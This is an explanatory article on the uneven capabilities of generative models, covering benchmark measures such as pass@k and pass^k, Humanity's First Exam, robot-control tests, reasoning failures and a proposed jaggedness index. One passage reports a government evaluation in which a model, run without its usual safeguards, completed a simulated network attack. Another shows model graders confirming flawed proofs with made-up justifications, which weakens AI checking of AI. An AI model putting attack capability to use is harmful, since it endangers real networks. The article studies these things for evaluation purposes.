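# Uneven capabilities in generative models: where they are strong, where they fail, and how to predict the worst case

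## What are uneven capabilities and worst-case failures?

Generative models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text, images or other data and then produce new material of the same kind. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Generative models have uneven capabilities. A model can do specialist work at a very high level and then fail at something most adults would find easy. Researchers use the term jaggedness for this pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which differs from that of people.

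Two results from one week of November 2026 show how uneven the capabilities of generative models are. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 24 November Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of 544 elementary questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Several models from different companies fail to give the correct answer, which is green, yellow,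 white, blue, blue.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because Claude did not work alone. The Hindustan Times story *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge's long preparation let him steer Claude, and that he has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used. When he asked Claude to write the proof out in words, he got 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. The leading models also usually answer questions like the neon sign correctly. On a single attempt, the best five get 96 to 98% of the exam right, even though Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five test models had each answered incorrectly in four tries. A model may read the sign correctly on one attempt and misread it on another, which is different from never being able to read it.

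People disagree about how much the proof implies about models' other abilities. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw proving the Riemann Hypothesis as the agreed warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The article also raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that models could solve the hardest problems in those fields but still struggle to plan a wedding.

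### Training, sampling and scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The text is whatever people have put into digital form. The Indian Express lists Wikipedia articles, news stories and computer programs as examples, and notes that such data contains comparatively little about the physical world.

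A freshly pretrained model continues text, and later training teaches it to answer questions. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the attempts that score well more probable. When a program can do the scoring, as with equations or code, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pretraining therefore covers whatever people happened to write down, while later training covers the tasks that developers chose and had some way to score.

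To produce an answer, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model has to count the mugs in a picture and gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1. On average, one answer in ten will be "5". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the chance of "4" rises from 90% to about 98.8%. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

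Greedy decoding removes random sampling but not error. If the model had given "5" the higher probability, it would answer "5" every time. Greedy decoding is also not perfectly repeatable in practice. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 on this point, and *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures the effect. Four fairly small models answered 6,596 wordings of 902 school mathematics problems twice under identical greedy settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes flipped between right and wrong because of variation in the systems that run the models. The flips went about equally in both directions, so overall accuracy did not shift.

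Most published scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of instances (single questions or tasks) with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share of instances the model got right with one attempt at each. A score of 90% only estimates the chance that the model succeeds in one attempt at an instance drawn at random from that set. It doesn't show which instances the model fails, or whether it would fail the same ones again.

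A capability profile recovers some of this by reporting performance separately for each kind of task. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It scored 13.2 out of 15 (88%) on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24, and 41% on a set of visual puzzles where the human average was 64.2%. The average of the model's two scores is about 65%, which is far too low for its mathematics and far too high for its puzzle-solving. Profiles also go out of date quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, the model's successor, scored 75% on the same puzzles.

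### Where the idea comes from

Morris and colleagues trace the observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1988 that high-level reasoning needs relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people find effortless, needs a great deal. They find the same pattern in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

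In a 2023 study of knowledge workers using AI, Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the line between tasks AI can take over and those it cannot, which does not follow how difficult people find them. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he said that some things work extremely well while others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which". In people, he added, abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. The newspaper also reports that when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

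Moravec wrote about how much computation tasks require, Dell'Acqua and colleagues about the division of work, and Karpathy about how abilities relate to one another. All of them compare one task with another, so their descriptions don't cover a model that gets the same task right one day and wrong the next. Much of the recent work on reliability is about this inconsistency.

### Three worst cases

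A worst case is the poorest result over a particular set, but people often use the phrase without saying which set they mean. Three sets are common.

A model's worst case over tasks is the lowest point of its capability profile. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is a test of visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. People averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6% overall and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. But a zero here means none out of five, so a model with a true success rate of 30% on a task would still score zero about one time in six.

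The worst case over wordings is a model's worst result across different phrasings of the same task. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which small changes in wording that kept the meaning intact shifted models' results considerably. Someone who tests only one of the many possible phrasings may happen to pick one on which the model does unusually well.

The worst case over repeated attempts also holds the wording fixed, so only the sampling varies, along with small instabilities in the computing systems. The same study ran each of its data science prompts about 100 times and found instability that a single run would have missed. This worst case is meaningful only when the number of attempts is stated. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on a question will get through ten attempts without a failure about 90% of the time, but through 100 attempts only about 37%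 of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt that shows no failures in a few samples may still have some chance of failing.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

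pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and a benchmark averages these values over its tasks. With k = 1 both are ordinary accuracy.

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on the job. A mathematician with a large computing budget cares about pass@k, because a proof only has to come out right once and Lean rejects the bad attempts at no risk to anybody. A company whose model handles refunds cares about pass^k, because every customer gets one attempt and there may be nobody checking it. Kelly and colleagues take pass^k from Yao and colleagues (2024), whose τ-bench benchmark tests models that deal with users and tools. In these terms, the contrast between the Riemann Hypothesis and the neon sign is partly one between a best case and a worst case.

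Two imaginary models both solve 90% of tasks on average. Model A has a 10% chance of failing every task, while Model B always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the rest.

| | Accuracy (k = 1) | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: random slips | 90% | 99.99% | about 66% |
| Model B: fixed weak spots | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A's chance of failing four times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, and its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656. Repeating a task does not change Model B's result. The two models have the same average, so the average alone cannot distinguish them.

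The two models need different treatment. Asking Model A three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy from 90% to 97.2% if the attempts are independent, but uses three times the compute. On the tasks Model B fails, the same vote returns the same wrong answer and makes it look more reliable. Model B needs further training, a tool that does the failing part of the work, or a person who takes over the tenth of tasks it gets wrong. Handing those tasks to a person requires knowing which ones they are. Once that is known, Model B is arguably easier to work with, because Model A can fail on any task.

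Real models fall between the two. For a given average, Model A has the widest possible gap between pass@k and pass^k, and Model B has none, so the size of the gap shows roughly where a model lies. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark built on Chinese chess, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro three tries at each of 119 positions. The model succeeded on 22.1% of attempts. If its failures were random and equally likely on every position, pass@3 would be about 53% and pass^3 about 1%. If they all came from fixed weak spots, both would be 22.1%. The measured pass@3 was 38.7% (46 positions solved at least once), and the measured pass^3 was 5.9% (seven solved every time).

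An older figure suggests that failures are even more concentrated in fixed weak spots. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta (2025) that the success rate of an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when it has to succeed on eight in a row. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every task in every run, its success rate over eight runs would be less than 2%, so it must have had a sizeable group of tasks that it almost always got right.

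On elementary questions, the leading models look more like Model A, in that they mostly have the ability to answer but are inconsistent. The top five in Kelly and colleagues' exam succeeded at least once on every family of four related questions, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires success across repeated runs and variants. However, a model could fail one of the four questions in a family every time and still get full marks on the lenient measure.

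As models improve, the balance between occasional and consistent failures can shift. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the root causes of faults, with three passes over every case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, while the share solved in some passes but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Most of the improvement was therefore in consistency. Results also depended on the method. A one-shot approach missed 26% of the cases in all three passes, compared with 14 to 16% for two agents, and adding more votes probably wouldn't solve many of those cases.

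Telling slips from weak spots takes a lot of testing. With Luna, Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes, a spread wide enough to reverse a ranking based on one pass. Pass^k is even harder to estimate. When the Chinese chess study recomputed its results on random sets of ten positions, Gemini's pass^3 was zero about half the time.

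## Where are current models strong, and where do they fail?

The best results of late 2026 are in mathematics and programming. Besides the Riemann Hypothesis, Kelly and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and OpenAI's formally verified progress in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. According to the Russian-language report *Tencent вступила в гонку математических прорывов* (2026), Tencent's model Hy4 solved 52 open problems by itself and another 12 within HyProver, a system in which several AI agents search for a solution together. The count of 64 is Tencent's own. The company has published the solutions and the model's working, so mathematicians can check them, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort people had already put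 into each problem.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* describes a simulated attack on the network of a fictional research company. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, took five months to design, build and secure the network. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, completed the attack in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the institute ran the model without the safeguards that normally stop it from assisting in attacks, but it still regards the result as a conservative estimate of the model's abilities.

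Models have also improved quickly on some tests meant to expose their weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In the foundation's November figures, relayed by the AI blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. That score depended on the harness, the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its actions. With the foundation's standard harness, the same model scored 70.3%. A capability profile therefore describes a model and its harness together, and changing the harness can remove what looked like a weakness of the model.

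Users complain about a weakness in Astra that these tests don't measure. In thezvi's view, the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. One user reported that it finished a mathematics project that had taken two months with another model. At the company Every, nobody on the 30-person team who tried the model went back to it. The team found it worse than its predecessors at writing, and said it stopped too early when asked to build whole programs. These are impressions from people who chose to comment, and others liked the model. But they are consistent with a model that performs best when someone has already stated the problem exactly.

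### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues began building Humanity's First Exam with social media posts in which people showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these examples into 500 trial questions and sorted the questions into 23 narrow skills. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, that each test a single skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five test models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which the team ran in May and June 2026, also had to answer it incorrectly. These conditions were met by 321 seeds, and the final exam has 136 families built from seeds, covering 20 skills.

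Each family consists of a seed and three variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. For every seed, at least three of four human raters had answered correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The exam has 544 questions, of which 316 include an image. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 private so that companies can't train on the answers. All the answers are text. Kelly and colleagues left out image-generation tasks because the results are harder to mark objectively.

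Each of the 18 models tested attempted every question six times, without web search or the ability to run code. On a single attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%. All three scored above the human raters' average.

The main measure, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family of four questions only if it answers every question correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for Astra to 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The weaker models mostly had the ability to answer too. In a group of 12 models that included the best and the worst, every model succeeded at least once on at least 98.5% of the families.

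The exam is harder than a random collection of easy questions because a seed could get in only if at least one model answered it incorrectly. Five models tried each seed four times, for 20 tries in total. If each try had a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one error would turn up about 64% of the time. With a 1% chance, that would still happen about 18% of the time. The error rates therefore don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions in general, where the rate is presumably lower.

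The selection may also have affected the ranking. Of the five models used to choose seeds, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models tend to have the same weak spots as older models from the same company, the exam may be somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took the first two places on single attempts. Future versions will probably have a similar selection effect, because Google is running a competition for everyday questions that current models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

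### Are the failures random or concentrated?

Astra's drop from 97.8% on single attempts to 92.4% on family pass^4 is much smaller than random errors would cause, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. If a model had the same chance of answering every question correctly, and its errors were independent, its family pass^4 would be that chance raised to the 16th power. That would be about 70% for Astra (0.978^16), 65% for Sol and 59% for Gemini 4 Neon, yet all of the top five scored at least 80.5%. If instead all of Astra's errors came from families in which it always failed, its family pass^4 would equal its single-attempt score of 97.8%. The measured 92.4% is much closer to that than to 70%.

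By a rough estimate, Astra's errors fell in at most 15 of the 136 families. It gave about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264, which would have affected about 56 families if they had been scattered at random. The usual estimate of pass^4 from six samples, which comes from τ-bench, is the share of the 15 possible sets of four answers in which every answer is right. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five of the 15 sets are fully correct, so a family with any error loses at least two thirds of its credit. Astra lost 7.6% of the total credit, or about ten families' worth, which gives the limit of 15 families.

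Astra is almost flawless on about nine tenths of the families. It is inconsistent on the rest but doesn't always fail, since each of the top five succeeded at least once on every family. Its errors combine Model A's random slips with Model B's weak spots.

Failures cluster on harder work as well. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 19.3% of individual runs when it attempted each of 87 agent tasks five times. If every task had been equally difficult and the runs independent, it would have passed all five runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 12 tasks, or 13.8%. It passed another 12 tasks at least once but not every time, so a single successful run could not have shown whether the model would pass that task reliably.

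The amount of inconsistency is hard to measure. In the same study, Sonnet's results varied between runs on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. At that rate, a random draw of 50 tasks would contain about 13 such tasks on average, but a separate campaign on 50 of the tasks, with the same configuration, found variation on 23 (46%).

How often a model completes a long chain of steps depends partly on whether its errors are concentrated in a few difficult steps. Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks because small errors compound. If errors are independent and each step is 97% accurate, the chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake is just under half. If errors are concentrated, many long tasks will succeed, but those that contain a difficult step will fail much more often than you would expect from the average.

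### Seeing and handling objects

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the exam's remaining wrong answers. According to Rojas, mistakes about position, direction or path make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting separate objects another 23%. Visual errors are common partly because 58% of the questions contain an image, but questions with an image still produced wrong answers at roughly twice the rate of questions without one, or more.

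Kelly and colleagues found that letting models generate more intermediate reasoning before they answer improved visual perception far less than it improved performance on text and symbolic tasks. One plausible reason is that a model can catch an arithmetic mistake by reasoning further because the numbers are still in the text. If it has misjudged which of two lines passes in front, further reasoning may start from the same misjudgment.

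The contrasts are even sharper in robot control, where a model must act on what it sees. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced new room layouts and lighting.

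All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, the models placed five dishes in the rack in total. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, and completed everything required on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. The models persistently struggled to grasp objects. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it.

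Some of this difficulty may come from the controls. Laurente-Ticong also reports an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once, and it succeeded in all ten. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the improvement came without any change to the model, much like the rise from 70.3% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

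### Failures of reasoning

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) organizes a large, scattered literature in two ways, first by the kind of reasoning a task needs. Embodied reasoning deals with the physical world and acting in it, as in the robot tasks. Informal reasoning covers everyday and social judgment, and formal reasoning covers logic, mathematics and code.

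The second way to classify failures is by type. Fundamental failures come from how models are built and trained, and affect many tasks. Application-specific failures are limited to one area, such as judging what another person believes. In a robustness failure, a model does well on a task until someone changes it slightly. These types overlap. For example, Song and colleagues class cognitive biases as fundamental but note that they appear in practice as a lack of robustness.

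One fundamental failure is weak working memory. Earlier information interferes with later updates much more in language models than in people. A model that has seen a meeting's date change several times might give one of the old dates. Models also have trouble suppressing a habitual response when the context has changed. Their answers can depend on the order of the information, on a number they saw early on, or on which of two logically equivalent phrasings the user chose.

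In social reasoning, GPT-4, from 2023, struggled with classic tests of whether somebody understands that another person holds a false belief, which children usually pass. Later models such as o1-mini solved many of the standard versions, but small changes to the stories still caused errors. Models' moral judgments have also changed when researchers reworded or translated a question.

Much of this research used models from 2025 or earlier, so the survey is a better guide to where models have failed than to how today's models perform. But some of the weaknesses persisted into 2026. Humanity's First Exam has 13 families that test whether a model can follow strict instructions that require it to suppress its natural output. Every seed in those families had caused an error in at least one of the five models that Kelly and colleagues tried in May and June.

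### Solving a problem and judging a solution

Models can be much better at solving a problem than at recognizing a bad solution to it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with solutions to mathematics problems that had the right answer but faulty reasoning. They created the faults by removing a necessary fact from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Because the final answer was right, a model could not detect the fault by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

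Sun and colleagues had nine models solve the original problems and grade solutions on a scale from 0 to 3. They counted a grade as correct if the model gave 3 to a flawless solution or less than 3 to a flawed one. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, and they graded well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was faulty, OpenAI's o1 got only 25.2% of the grades right. Newer models did better, with GPT-5 at 51.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.4%, the best result.

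The gap between solving problems and judging solutions was smaller for people. Among 195 American adults, accuracy was 80.8% at solving problems and 74.5% at spotting faulty solutions. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants worked only with grade-school problems, while the models also graded solutions to harder problems and did worse on those. Most of the models were worse than the average participant at spotting faulty solutions, but Claude Fable 5 was better. People took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, whereas models generated more text when grading faulty solutions than when solving problems.

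Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "answer confirmation bias". They read the models' written reasoning and found that a model had often solved the problem itself, seen that the answers matched, and then overlooked the faulty step or made up a justification for it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution about toy cars that relied on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". It dismissed the jargon as unnecessary and credited the student with an equation the student had not written.

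That example also shows a difficulty with the test. The solution's jargon includes the statement that 20 is the number which, when doubled, completes the set of 60, and a generous teacher might accept that as the missing equation. Similarly, a grader may consider a deleted step too obvious to need writing down, and people did little better than chance on solutions with deleted steps. Some of the models' errors could therefore be due to leniency, although the instructions explained that such solutions counted as flawed.

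Experiments on the internals of four openly available models suggest that leniency is only part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal values. They found some representation of whether reasoning was valid, but the models did not reliably represent the faulty solutions as invalid. When the researchers replaced the internal values produced by a right final answer with those produced by a wrong one, the models' verdicts reversed in a substantial share of cases, even though the faulty reasoning was the same.

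This weakness limits how well one model can check another. A checker that mostly confirms the final answer will catch wrong answers, but it can pass an argument that reaches the right answer by luck or by assuming it. Training a model specifically to judge individual steps does not reliably solve the problem, since Sun and colleagues also found similar failures in process reward models, which developers train this way.

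## Does the unevenness lie in the models or in the comparison with people?

A model that scores 95% on one test and 25% on another is not necessarily uneven, because the second test may be harder. To compare the scores, researchers need to measure how hard each test is, and they usually do this by looking at how well people do. People have uneven abilities too, and under the definition Morris and colleagues use, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as a typical group of people would count as smooth.

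Some kinds of unevenness are visible without comparing models with people. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several from earlier research. For example, larger models may do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, and accuracy can fall when a model uses more computation to reason. But the contrast between a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a misread neon sign is surprising only because people find proving the hypothesis so much harder than reading a sign.

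### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. The result, called a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. They clip z-scores at a limit C, such as 3, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

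z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

J = √[(1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the human average and standard deviation, N is the number of tasks, and z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores. J is zero when the model has the same clipped z-score on every task, so a model that is equally far below people on every task counts as perfectly smooth.

Their worked example uses the mathematics competition and the visual puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro performed so differently. The last row of the table adds an imaginary model with perfect scores.

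| | Mathematics (out of 15) | Visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: average and standard deviation | 6.24 and 3.5 | 64.2% and 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15 (z = 2.50) | 100% (z = 1.57) | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the z-scores. Morris and colleagues read the fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 as a sign that Gemini was becoming smoother. It was on these two tests, but any progress would probably have lowered J, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could raise its mathematics z-score by at most 0.51 before reaching full marks, while its puzzle z-score could rise by 2.59. Even a model with full marks on both tests would be somewhat jagged by this measure, because full marks are more standard deviations above the human average on the mathematics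 test than on the puzzles.

The index also depends heavily on which tasks go into it. If eight more mathematics tests were added and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99 on each, its J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90. That drop is as large as the one between the two Gemini models, even though the model itself would not have changed.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert, but they don't describe the puzzle baseline that way. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on the competition, with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be about 8. Clipping z-scores at 3 would reduce it to 3 and give the model a J of 2.01.

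The clipping limit also affects the results. A limit of 2 leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.50 but lowers Gemini 3 Pro to 0.76, and a limit of 1.5 makes the perfect model perfectly smooth. Clipping has the greatest effect on tests that nearly everyone passes, like the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam. If people averaged 96% on a test with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that scored 90% and one that scored 0% would both have a z-score of −3 after clipping at 3.

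Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later research. They also mention an alternative that uses medians, which are less sensitive to extreme scores. With a long list of tasks and a fixed baseline, J could show whether one model is more uneven than another, but a single value means little without them.

### Scores that rise together

Models' abilities are highly correlated in benchmark data, as people's abilities are, although Karpathy contrasted jagged models with people on this point. The research organization Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

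Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general factor behind the scores. One common way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. Researchers first rescale every test so that its scores have the same average and spread. Then they look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to another, which is the first principal component, and calculate its share of the total variation. For K tests that all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the share is

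(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five unrelated tests it would be 20%, and with a correlation of 0.875 between every pair it would be 90%.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 models that had only been pretrained. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. Within a family of models trained in similar ways, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

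Newer studies have also found a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor accounts for almost 70%, although up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. The number of factors found varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three with another from that year that found only one.

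*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40 to 60% for people. Taken at face value, this result means that models' abilities are more closely correlated than people's.

The comparison is misleading, though, because the models come from different years. As Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, so almost any two tests will give the same ranking. Spelling and arithmetic scores would similarly rise together in a group of children aged 5 to 18, since the older ones would do better at both. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

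Models released closer together seem to have less in common. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. He links the drop to the arrival of models specialized in reasoning. But the later group has only four models, too few to confirm a second factor. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, which leaves few real differences to detect.

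### How a common factor can coexist with large gaps

A strong common factor does not rule out huge gaps between a model's abilities. The following imaginary scores show why.

| | Mathematics | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 10% |
| Model Y | 75% | 25% |
| Model Z | 90% | 40% |
| Average adult | 40% | 95% |

The three models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so one component accounts for all the variation. Yet every model is far better than the average adult at mathematics and far worse at counting. The analysis doesn't show this because it first subtracts each test's average across the models, which is 75% for mathematics and 25% for counting. This removes the 50-point gap between the tests from every model's scores and leaves only the differences among the models.

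The same thing happens when researchers put models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from the models' scores. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single overall score. If all models do badly at counting, the method will rate the counting test as difficult, even if a child could pass it. A single scale also can't accurately represent both the average adult and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it has to place one above the other, and the model did better at mathematics but worse at the puzzles.

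The common factor is therefore useful for choosing between models. If Model Z is better than Model X at mathematics, it is probably better at counting too. But someone who needs to know whether Model Z can count the boxes in a warehouse has to test it on counting.

Some unevenness also appears when models are compared with each other rather than with people. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation in scores, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights. The second component is higher for models that do relatively well on tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer, and relatively poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This component was only borderline significant,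 and the analysis filled in missing scores using similar models, but the pattern fits what people generally believed Anthropic's priorities were at the time.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. One is that a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. The other is that models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. If the second explanation is right, abilities improve together only where developers have worked on them, so models could stay weak at a neglected task while their average scores rise. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

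### What people expect from a correct answer

Failures also seem surprising because people draw conclusions about a model from very few examples. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these conclusions the human generalization function. It takes a question and a model's answer that a person has seen, and gives the person's updated estimate of the chance that the model will get a different question right.

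These estimates affect how well a model does in use, because people decide what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is at least as good on every question. But suppose people correctly conclude that the first can do only arithmetic, and wrongly assume that the second can do all mathematics. If they ask the second equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it will get two thirds right. The first will get everything right, because they will ask it only arithmetic questions.

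To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked participants in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered another question and asked for a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom does not change most people's view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a predictor during the survey to find pairs that would change people's estimates.

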